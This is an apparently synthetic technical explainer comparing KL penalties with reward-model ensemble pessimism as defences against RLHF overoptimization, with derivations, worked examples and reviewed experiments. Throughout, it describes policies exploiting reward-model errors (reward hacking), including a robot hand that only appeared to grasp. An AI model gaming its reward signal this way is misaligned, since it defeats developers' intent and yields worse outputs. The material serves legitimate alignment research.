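# Reward-model ensembles and uncertainty penalties compared with KL regularization against overoptimization

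## Why learned rewards are overoptimized, and two ways to restrain the policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. Developers first train a reward model, a second neural network that scores how good a response to a prompt is. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well. The score is only an estimate of what people want, and with enough of this training the language model produces responses that the reward model scores too highly. From then on, further training raises the score but makes the responses worse.

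Developers can restrain the language model with a KL penalty, which lowers its reward as it moves away from the model it started as. They can also lower the reward wherever the score looks uncertain, an approach called pessimism.

### Training a reward model

RLHF usually starts from comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gathered about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

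The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns choices into scores. It assumes that each response *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Stiennon and colleagues built the reward model from a language model that could already write summaries. They added an output layer that produces a single number and trained the model to minimize −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the comparisons, where y_w is the summary the annotator chose and y_l is the other. The loss shrinks as the chosen summary's score rises relative to the other's.

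This loss depends only on score differences, so adding a constant to every response's score for a given prompt doesn't change it. A single score therefore means little until the zero point is fixed. Stiennon and colleagues fixed it by shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. The arbitrary zero point also makes it harder to combine several reward models. The labels are also noisy. On a subset of Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

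### Optimizing the policy

The policy is the language model being trained, and the reference policy is the fixed model it started from. Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to exploit a reward model and doesn't change the policy's weights. It draws *n* responses from the reference policy, scores them all, and returns the highest-scoring one.

RLHF usually updates the policy's weights with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy writes a response token by token, the reward model scores the finished text, and PPO raises the probability of the tokens that led to a better score than expected. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a limit on each update. Once an action's probability has moved by more than a set ratio (20% worked best on the paper's simulated robotics tasks), the objective offers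 no further gain for moving it in the same direction. But this limit is relative to a recent version of the policy, so many small updates can still move the policy far from the reference policy. This is why RLHF usually adds a separate KL penalty.

That distance is what "drift" means here. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference policy:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

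KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. If a policy's typical response is about 150 times as likely under that policy as under the reference policy, the policy has drifted by about 5 nats.

For best-of-n the drift has a neat formula. Give each response a rank *u* between 0 and 1, the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. A single draw has a uniformly distributed rank, while the best of *n* draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of the ratio between the two densities is log n + (n−1) log u, and log u averages −1/n for the best of *n*, so

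$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

At *n* = 12,500 this comes to about 8.4 nats. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) stopped there because the KL divergence grows only logarithmically with *n*, while the compute needed grows in proportion to *n*. Generating and scoring 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts took roughly 700 hours on an A100 graphics processor. Reaching 10 nats requires an *n* of around 60,000, according to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*.

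Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Always choosing the better output only doubles its probability, so the true drift can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as *n* increases. The formula is accurate when the reference policy is unlikely to produce the same response twice in *n* draws. This should usually hold for long free-form answers, but it will not for one-word answers.

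### Overoptimization

Experiments on this problem track the proxy reward, which is the learned score the policy is trying to raise, and the gold reward, which the experimenters treat as the truth. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, plotted both against the policy's drift. The two rewards rose together at first, then the gold reward flattened, peaked and declined while the proxy reward kept climbing. Later work starts from this divergence, which is called overoptimization.

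The same thing happens with human judges. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues optimized policies against a reward model to varying degrees and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with reference summaries. Labelers found that light optimization improved the summaries and heavier optimization made them worse. With the heaviest optimization, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* includes an overoptimized summary of a Reddit post asking whether 28 was too old to take up gymnastics, which begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons".

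Selection on noise explains part of overoptimization. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward *X* plus an independent error *Z*, both normally distributed. Choosing responses for their high proxy reward partly selects for positive errors, so on average only a fraction Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) of the apparent gain is real. With equal variances, that fraction is half. Because the real gain still grows with the apparent gain, this kind of error cannot make the gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the link between proxy and gold reward weakening as the policy drifts and its responses leave the range on which the reward model learned. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the comparison data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

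### The KL penalty

The KL penalty makes drift expensive. The policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

where β sets the price of one nat in units of reward. In PPO the charge comes off the reward of each response, as β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for including it: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy near the sort of text that the reward model saw in training.

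This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into β log Z(x) − β D_KL(π ‖ π*), a step that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, also uses. The KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when π = π*, so the best policy under a KL penalty is the reference policy with each response reweighted by exp(reward/β). A finite PPO run only approaches this policy.

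In a hypothetical example, the reference policy nearly always gives an ordinary response with proxy reward 0, but once in a million times it produces nonsense that the reward model wrongly scores 2. With β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the nonsense by e², about 7.4, so it remains very rare. With β = 0.1, the factor is e²⁰, about 485 million, and the optimal policy produces almost nothing else. A large enough β suppresses the exploit, but it would equally suppress an excellent answer that was just as rare and scored just as high, because the formula doesn't depend on whether the reward is correct.

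### Pessimism

Pessimism puts the charge somewhere else. In place of r(x, y), the policy maximizes a deliberately low estimate, in its simplest form

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, u(x,y)$$

where *u* estimates how uncertain the score is and λ sets how much that uncertainty costs.

The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns a policy from a fixed log of past decisions. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explained the danger with a choice among actions whose average payoffs are unknown. The obvious estimate of an action's payoff is its average in the log. If payoff noise has standard deviation 1, that average has a typical error of 1/√N after N tries. If every action is truly worth 0, an action tried 100 times will average within a few tenths of 0, while an action tried once can easily average 1 or more.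 An algorithm that picks the highest average will therefore tend to pick a rarely tried action because its estimate is inaccurate.

An algorithm that can experiment often adds a bonus for uncertainty, because trying an uncertain action provides information about it. An offline algorithm can't collect new data, so Jin and colleagues subtracted the same quantity as a penalty. They proved that if the penalty is, with high probability, at least as large as the estimation error everywhere, the resulting policy falls short of the best possible one by at most twice the penalty accumulated along the best policy's path. With this penalty, only sparse data about good actions still does harm. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a pessimistic algorithm avoids poorly covered regions even where the true value might be high.

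In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) applied the reward-minus-λu formula to simulated control tasks, with *u* measuring uncertainty in a learned model of how the world responds to actions. If *u* bounds that model's error, the penalized return is a lower bound on the true return, so it is safe to maximize. In practice, they estimated *u* from the variance their learned models predicted, which does not guarantee such a bound. Most earlier offline methods kept the policy close to the logged behavior, much as a KL penalty does. Yu and colleagues objected that this rules out improvements that lie outside the data. Their penalty depends on the model's estimated error, so the policy can depart from the logged behavior wherever the model still seems accurate.

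RLHF fits this description fairly well. The policy can generate new responses without limit, but nobody labels them, so the reward model has to extrapolate from a fixed set of comparisons. The usual proxy for *u* is the disagreement among an ensemble of reward models, and several rules can convert that disagreement into a lower reward.

The two restraints can penalize the same responses differently. Suppose two responses are equally rare under the reference policy and have equal proxy rewards, but one resembles the answers in the comparison data and the other is gibberish. A KL penalty treats them identically, whereas pessimism penalizes the gibberish more if *u* is higher for it. Now suppose the reference policy already commits some fault often, such as padding. Shifting toward it adds few nats of KL divergence, so the KL penalty barely discourages it. Pessimism discourages it only if the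 reward models disagree about padding. If they all overrate it, *u* is small where it should be large. Jin and colleagues' theorem requires the penalty to cover the error, so its guarantee does not hold in that case.

### Reading a reward-KL frontier

Experimenters compare restraints by plotting gold reward against drift. A method's reward-KL frontier is the highest gold reward it reaches at each amount of drift, and one method beats another at a given drift if its frontier is higher there. According to Beirami and colleagues, drift matters because a policy that has moved little has largely kept the reference policy's abilities.

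Final scores alone can mislead, because a restraint that merely stops the policy earlier on the same curve, nearer the peak, will finish with a higher gold reward than an unrestrained run. Stopping the unrestrained run sooner would have achieved the same gain. Whether the KL penalty does more than this is an empirical question, and much of the case for pessimism depends on the answer.

Comparing PPO with best-of-n at equal KL from the initial policy also doesn't make sense. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL to reach the same amount of optimization and overoptimization. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting the proxy or the true reward, and a small, targeted change can alter behavior a great deal while adding very few nats. Comparisons are safe when they keep the optimizer fixed and vary the restraint.

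Plotting the vertical axis of these curves takes far more human judgments than most laboratories can afford, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human judges. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Coste and colleagues explain that the gold model is normally much larger than the proxies because real human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture fully.

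This setup measures the gap between proxy and gold reward, but not the gap between gold reward and human judgment. Gao and colleagues warn that the results might not carry over to real feedback, for instance because reward models correlate substantially with one another. If the gold model and the proxies both overrate long answers, padding raises both scores and counts as an improvement. Stiennon and colleagues found evidence of such a length bias. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, the largest reward model they tested this way preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time.

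Human labels would close that gap but leave another, because people can also approve of the wrong thing. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball.

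## How disagreement among reward models becomes a lower reward

An ensemble of *k* reward models produces *k* scores for each response, r₁(x, y) to r_k(x, y). PPO and best-of-n sampling need a single number, so the developer has to choose how to combine the scores. If the scores are averaged, one member that scores a bad response far too high can still raise its reward. Taking the minimum prevents this, but then a single low score is enough to give a good response a low reward.

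### Combining the scores

Coste and colleagues used three rules. Writing r̄ for the average of the *k* scores, they are

$$\text{mean: } \bar r \qquad\quad \text{worst-case: } \min_i r_i \qquad\quad \text{variance-penalized: } \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

The mean rule averages the members' rewards and doesn't lower the result when they disagree. It relies on their errors cancelling, which works when the errors are independent and none is very large. If one member of five overrates a response by 5 points, the average still rises by 1 point, and a strongly optimized policy can exploit that increase.

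The worst-case rule uses the lowest score in the ensemble and relies on a much weaker assumption, that at least one member doesn't overrate the response. It also has no coefficient to tune. However, a score that is low only by chance can become the reward. If members' scores vary independently around a common value with normal errors, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below that value, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below. This reduction grows with the spread of the scores, so with an ensemble like this the worst-case rule acts much like a penalty on the standard deviation. The reduction can change the optimal policy only if it differs between responses, because subtracting a constant from all the rewards for a prompt leaves that policy unchanged.

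The variance-penalized rule treats disagreement as a sign of error and subtracts λ times the variance from the reward. The penalty is the same whether one member rates a response far too low or far too high.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) also tried using the median score, or the mean minus one standard deviation, as the reward in *Helping or Herding?*. With five members, the median stays within the range of the other three scores even if two are extreme. But if at least three members overrate a response, the median is too high as well.

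The penalty can use either the standard deviation or the variance of the scores. If every score doubles, the standard deviation doubles but the variance quadruples, so a λ that makes the variance penalty suit one ensemble can make it much too harsh for another. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, a method for choosing among candidate responses that divide raters, give a different reason for each penalty. A standard-deviation penalty comes from a lower confidence bound on the average, as in Jin and colleagues' example of rarely tried actions, and it shrinks as the number of scores grows. A variance penalty reflects aversion to risk, which more scores don't remove.

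In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) penalize the standard deviation of the ensemble members' scores after subtracting its average over all responses seen so far, because the members score on different scales. The subtraction keeps the penalty from lowering rewards overall and gives a small bonus to responses on which the members agree more than average. It doesn't change which response scores highest, since at any given moment it shifts every reward by the same amount.

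### A worked example

Suppose the policy can respond to a prompt with an honest answer, exploit A, or exploit B. All five reward models in the ensemble score the honest answer at about 1. One of them badly overrates exploit A, and all five overrate exploit B. The reference policy gives the honest answer 90% of the time and each exploit 5% of the time.

| | Honest answer | Exploit A | Exploit B |
|---|---|---|---|
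| Members' scores | 1.2, 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 | 6.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 |
| Mean | 1.04 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| Variance | 0.010 | 4.844 | 0.004 |
| Lowest score | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.90 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.03 | −0.82 | 2.00 |

With β = 1, reweighting the reference probabilities by exp(reward/β) gives these optimal policies:

| Rule | Honest answer | Exploit A | Exploit B |
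|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 80.5% | 7.8% | 11.7% |
| Worst-case | 84.4% | 2.8% | 12.7% |
| Variance-penalized, λ = 0.5 | 86.6% | 0.75% | 12.6% |

Under the mean rule, exploit A becomes more common than it was in the reference policy, entirely because of one score of 6.0. The variance penalty lowers its reward by 2.42 points, which almost eliminates the exploit. Exploit B loses only 0.002 points because the ensemble members agree about it. Its share rises slightly, since the probability removed from exploit A goes to the other two responses roughly in proportion to their existing shares.

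If the honest answer has a gold reward of 1 and both exploits have a gold reward of 0, the average gold reward is 0.80 under the mean rule and 0.87 under the variance penalty. The reference policy averages 0.90, so in this example the variance penalty reduces the harm from optimization, but the result is still worse than not optimizing. The variance-penalized policy also drifts further from the reference policy, by 0.069 nats compared with 0.044, because nearly eliminating a response that used to appear 5% of the time counts as drift.

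A weaker KL penalty makes the remaining problem worse. With β = 0.1, exploit B gets 98% of the probability under the mean rule and 99.9% under the variance penalty. Only the KL penalty was limiting exploit B's probability, and no change to λ can do that instead.

### Why the scores need a shared zero point

The example assumes that a score of 1.0 means the same thing for every member. Bradley-Terry training doesn't ensure this, because each member's scores can include a different arbitrary constant C(x) for each prompt. More data doesn't determine the constant. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the estimated reward converges to the true one only up to an additive constant.

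Offsets between the reward models don't change the optimal policy under the mean rule, because they shift the average reward by the same amount for every response to a prompt.

The other rules can go badly wrong. Suppose that the member that overrates exploit A has an offset of −5.5 on this prompt. Its scores for the honest answer, exploit A and exploit B become −4.3, 0.5 and −3.5. The offset doesn't change how it ranks the three answers, but the five members' scores for exploit A are now 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, which looks like near-perfect agreement. For the honest answer, one score is −4.3 and the other four are near 1. The worst-case rule now ranks exploit A highest, at 0.4, with the honest answer at −4.3. The variance-penalized rule also ranks exploit A highest, at 0.50, with the honest answer at −2.31. Training with either rule would therefore push the policy toward exploit A, which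 the rule was supposed to suppress.

One stray offset doesn't distort the median here. But if the offsets of all five members lie far apart, the median always comes from the member with the middle offset and the minimum from the member with the lowest, so either way the developer is using only one of the five reward models. This is why Eisenstein and colleagues call the median and the minimum "meaningless" when members have different constant offsets.

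Stiennon and colleagues' method of shifting the scores so that reference summaries average 0 doesn't fully solve this, because it sets one constant for the whole model and the offsets can differ from prompt to prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues instead added a term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero. Written as a loss to minimize, it is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big) + \eta\,\big(r(x,y_w)+r(x,y_l)\big)^2$$

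with η = 0.01 on both of their preference datasets. Adding a constant *c* to both scores has no effect on the left-hand term, but it changes their sum *s* to *s* + 2*c*. The loss is therefore lowest at *c* = −*s*/2, where the two scores are equal and opposite. If every member learns a gap of 2 between two responses, every member should now score them +1 and −1. When a prompt has several comparisons, the best offset is the one that makes their sums average zero.

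The extra term can distort the scores a little. The scores of two good answers to the same prompt should have a positive sum, and those of two bad answers a negative sum, but the term pulls both sums toward zero. Keeping its weight η small limits this distortion. The term also acts only on prompts in the comparison data, so on a new prompt the ensemble members share a zero point only if they generalize in the same way.

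Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is factually consistent with its source, have no free constant, so Eisenstein and colleagues combined them without adjustment.

TRL, an open-source library for training language models, now includes the score-sum term as an option. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives 0.01 as an example value and lists the option as off by default, so anyone who trains an ensemble with the default settings and then takes the minimum of its rewards can run into the offset problem.

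Offsets don't explain all the disagreement between reward models. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, attached ten scoring layers to one frozen language model with about 2 billion parameters and trained them all on the same 50,000 or so comparisons. On each of four test sets, the median variance of the ten scores for a response was above 3.8. That is a standard deviation of nearly 2, and a gap of 2 between two responses' scores corresponds to a preference of about 88%. The difference between a layer's scores for a preferred and a rejected response, which cancels any offset, also varied substantially across layers, so the layers had learned different preferences.

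### An adversary who reweights the ensemble

The combining rules so far look like separate inventions. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived the mean, worst-case and variance-penalized rules from a single problem. They treat the reward of a response as a random quantity *r* with distribution *p*. For an ensemble, *p* gives each member's score a probability of 1/*k*. An imaginary adversary can replace *p* with any distribution *Q* to make the expected reward lower, but has to pay β_adv for every nat of KL divergence between *Q* and *p*. The effective reward is what remains after the adversary has done its best:

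$$\tilde r = \min_Q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta_{\text{adv}}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p) \Big\}$$

This is the KL-regularized objective with the signs reversed, and the same algebra solves it. Define

$$Q^*(r) = \frac{p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta_{\text{adv}}}}{C}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta_{\text{adv}}}\big]$$

Taking logarithms gives r = β_adv (log p − log Q* − log C). Substituting this for *r* in the adversary's objective cancels the log p terms and leaves

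$$\beta_{\text{adv}}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - \beta_{\text{adv}} \log C$$

The KL divergence can't be negative and is zero when *Q* = *Q*\*, so

$$\tilde r = -\beta_{\text{adv}} \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta_{\text{adv}}}\big]$$

For an ensemble, *Q*\* reweights the members in favor of those with low scores. On exploit A with β_adv = 1, the weight of the member with a score of 6.0 falls from 20% to 0.1%, which lowers the expected reward from 1.60 to 0.50. The adversary's penalty for ignoring one member of five is about log(5/4), or 0.22. Adding this to the expected reward gives an effective reward of 0.72.

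When β_adv is very large, the adversary can't afford to move away from *p*, and the effective reward becomes the mean. When β_adv is close to zero, reweighting costs almost nothing. To see what happens then, factor out the lowest score:

$$\tilde r = r_{\min} - \beta_{\text{adv}} \log\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{-(r_i - r_{\min})/\beta_{\text{adv}}}\Big)$$

As β_adv approaches zero, the terms for scores above the minimum vanish and the logarithm approaches a constant. Multiplying the logarithm by β_adv then takes the correction to zero, so the effective reward becomes the minimum score, as in the worst-case rule. For any positive, finite β_adv, the effective reward lies between the minimum and the mean, and is at most β_adv log *k* above the minimum. With five members and β_adv = 1, a single low score therefore limits the effective reward to 1.61 points above that score, however high the other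 four are.

The variance-penalized rule appears when *p* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The formula then reduces exactly to

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta_{\text{adv}}}$$

which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β_adv). The λ of 0.5 in the worked example corresponds to β_adv = 1.

Zou and colleagues use the same exponential formula to choose among responses, though their β is the inverse of the one here. They also consider a different adversary, with a fixed budget ρ of chi-squared divergence, which measures the average squared relative change in probability. The worst-case reward is then the mean minus √ρ standard deviations, as long as that doesn't require negative probabilities. They also note that adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the gap between the mean and the exponential formula, which they consider useful because learned rewards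 have no natural zero. This applies to a constant shared by all the scores, so an ensemble whose members have different offsets still needs a shared zero point.

Probability theory does not require the adversary. If *p* correctly described the uncertainty about the reward, a developer who only wanted the highest expected reward minus the KL penalty would use the mean reward. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic formula, +β log E[exp(r/β)], from a Bayesian view in which a response's chance of being "optimal" grows exponentially with its reward. With β = 1, that formula gives exploit A an effective reward of 4.41. Pessimism therefore needs a further assumption, either that *p* is unreliable or that a bad response does more harm than an equally unusual good one does good. Both are plausible for reward models under optimization.

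### Two coefficients, not one

The policy's β sets how strongly drift is penalized, while the adversary's β_adv reflects how much the developer distrusts the ensemble's scores. Hahami and colleagues say that the two can differ, but they set them equal for simplicity. The effective reward then becomes −β log E[exp(−r/β)], and the variance coefficient becomes 1/(2β), so developers do not have to tune λ.

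This default is far from the settings developers have used. Coste and colleagues used values of λ such as 0.1 and 0.5 with a KL coefficient of 0.01. Setting β_adv equal to that KL coefficient would have made λ 50 and the variance penalty on exploit A 242 points. The exact formula would give a smaller penalty, but with five members and β_adv = 0.01 its result can't exceed the lowest score by more than 0.016, so it would in effect be the worst-case rule. A λ between 0.1 and 0.5 corresponds to a β_adv between 1 and 5, which is 100 to 500 times the KL coefficient.

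Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned λ may be compensating for badly calibrated variances, which may well be part of the explanation. But the equality also forces a developer who uses a weak KL penalty to trust the reward models less, and there is no obvious reason why the two should be linked.

### Where the Gaussian form overshoots

The variance penalty can differ greatly from the formula it approximates. For Exploit A with β_adv = 1, the exact effective reward is 0.72, while the Gaussian form gives −0.82. The lowest of the five scores is 0.4, and no reweighting of the members can produce an average below that, so the penalty is harsher than even an adversary free to choose any weights could produce. Hahami and colleagues illustrate the same failure with ten members, eight of which score a response high and two low. When β_adv is small enough, the Gaussian form drops below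 all ten scores.

Variance treats deviations above and below the mean alike, so it doesn't reflect the direction in which scores are skewed. Exploit A has almost the same variance, about 4.84, as a hypothetical response that four members score 6.0 and one scores 0.5, even though a single low score among high ones is the stronger warning. For the hypothetical response, the variance penalty gives 2.48 and the exact formula gives 2.09, so the penalty is slightly too lenient in this case.

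The exact formula has a series expansion whose next term accounts for skew:

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta_{\text{adv}}} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta_{\text{adv}}^2} - \cdots$$

where κ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean. Hahami and colleagues propose adding such terms for asymmetric distributions without heavy tails. For exploit A this makes matters worse: the term adds 2.66, which brings the effective reward to 1.84, higher than the plain mean. The scores are too spread out relative to β_adv for the first few terms to be useful.

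The variance penalty's overshooting does no harm in the worked example, because exploit A should have no probability. The penalty leaves it with 0.75%, compared with 3.4% under the exact formula with β_adv = 1. But a correct, unusual answer whose quality only one ensemble member detects could have the same five scores, and the variance penalty would suppress it just as much.

### Estimating the spread from five scores

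The formulas take *p* as known, but a real ensemble provides only a few draws from it. For normally distributed scores, the relative error of a variance estimated from *K* members is √(2/(K−1)). Hahami and colleagues put this at about 71% for five members. It is still 47% for ten, and reaching 10% would take about 200. With five members, a response whose true variance is 1 will routinely get an estimate of 0.3 or 1.7. At this size, dividing the sum of squared deviations by 4, as Hahami and colleagues do, instead of by 5, as Coste and colleagues do, also raises the penalty by a quarter.

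These errors don't simply average out during optimization, because a policy that searches among many responses tends to favor those whose variance the ensemble underestimates, for the same reason it favors those whose reward the ensemble overestimates.

The exact formula is also hard to estimate from a few scores. The estimate is too high on average, which means too little pessimism, and when β_adv is small it depends almost entirely on the lowest score. Hahami and colleagues therefore recommend the Gaussian form as the default for small ensembles, since skew and higher terms are even harder to estimate than variance. This is reasonable when the scores are roughly symmetric. But an exploit that works on one ensemble member makes them very asymmetric, so the Gaussian form is least accurate on some of the responses the penalty is meant to catch.

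Calibration matters as well as sample size, because the variance is only useful if it tracks how wrong the reward models are likely to be. Hahami and colleagues argue that ordinary comparison data makes this harder, since an annotator who leans 51% toward a response produces the same label as one who is 99% sure. They suggest recording annotators' confidence and training with a loss that preserves it, such as the Brier score, the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome.

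A small ensemble can also miss a disagreement. Suppose four out of five reward models that a training procedure might produce would overrate some response. If an ensemble consists of five independent draws, all five will overrate the response about 33% of the time. In those cases the measured variance is close to zero, so the mean, the minimum and the variance-penalized score are nearly the same.

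## What a KL penalty achieves on its own

When every ensemble member makes the same mistake, only the KL penalty still restrains the policy. The penalty might let the policy earn more gold reward for a given amount of drift from the initial policy, or it might only make the policy stop drifting sooner. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2022 experiments are the usual starting point for deciding which.

### How gold reward rises and falls with drift

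Gao and colleagues trained GPT-3 models on the kind of instructions used for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. Most runs used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. The preferred response in each label was always the one with the higher gold-model score, so the labels contained no noise. The KL penalty was zero in all but one set of runs.

Write *d* for the square root of the drift, and *a* and *b* for constants fitted separately to each method. The gold reward *R*, measured from the initial policy's average, then followed

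$$\text{best-of-}n:\; R = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\quad \text{reinforcement learning: } R = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The square root follows if the reference policy's rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Reweighting responses by exp(reward/β) then raises the average reward by σ²/β and produces a drift of σ²/(2β²) nats. Eliminating β gives a gain of σ√(2 × drift), so a gain of two standard deviations takes 2 nats and a gain of four takes 8. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved that, for any reward distribution, the largest possible gain is β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. In Gao and colleagues' formulas, *a* is the part of this growth that carries over to the gold reward, and *b* measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it.

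The best-of-n formula peaks at d = a/(2b), and the reinforcement learning formula peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero drift, so it probably fails very close to the start. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended this formula beyond PPO by fitting it to methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments as the gold reward.

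Larger proxies were harder to exploit. In the reinforcement learning runs, one value of *a* fitted every proxy size, while *b* fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Small changes in *b* matter a lot. With *a* = 1, for example, lowering *b* from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak in gold reward from a drift of 7 nats to 20 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same drift.

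More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size stayed close to chance. Training on the same data four times didn't change the gold reward, whereas four times as much new data improved it substantially. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data size.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which each response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward. A dataset of *M* comparisons covers at most 2*M* responses, and a policy can only choose intelligently among those. If a fraction *p* of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the gain in gold reward can't exceed

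$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\text{drift},\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Past roughly log(pM) nats, more drift buys nothing. Ten times as much data therefore supports only about 2.3 more nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained 80.3%. The first two are too close for those runs to settle the exact form, but √(log M) fit the larger proxies better. With either form, the useful amount of drift depends on the dataset, and a β tuned on a small dataset will probably be too strict for a much larger one.

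### What happened when Gao and colleagues added the penalty

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty coefficient β, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. When they plotted gold reward against drift, the curves for different values of β overlapped. A larger β made the policy settle at a smaller drift, but the unpenalized run had the same gold reward when it passed that drift. They called the effect "akin to early stopping" and, in an online discussion of the paper, said that early stopping alone could reach any point on the frontier.

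At equal drift, penalized runs had a higher proxy reward and therefore a larger gap between proxy and gold. This fits the objective, which favors high proxy reward per nat of drift and contains no term for the gold reward. Gao and colleagues guessed that penalized runs take many more steps to reach a given drift, and that the extra steps do "something weird".

Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that, under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the best policy for the proxy reward is the best policy for the gold reward with each response reweighted by exp(error/β), where the error is the proxy reward minus the gold reward. Raising β reduces the influence of the error and of the gold reward by the same factor. For a fixed proxy, changing β only moves the exact solution along a single curve.

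Gao and colleagues said they were less confident in this result than in the rest of the paper. They had evidence that other hyperparameters did not produce the same behavior, although they had also seen it recur in other environments. Even their runs without a KL penalty had some restraint, because PPO limits each update, which slows drift from the reference policy. They didn't know why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty.

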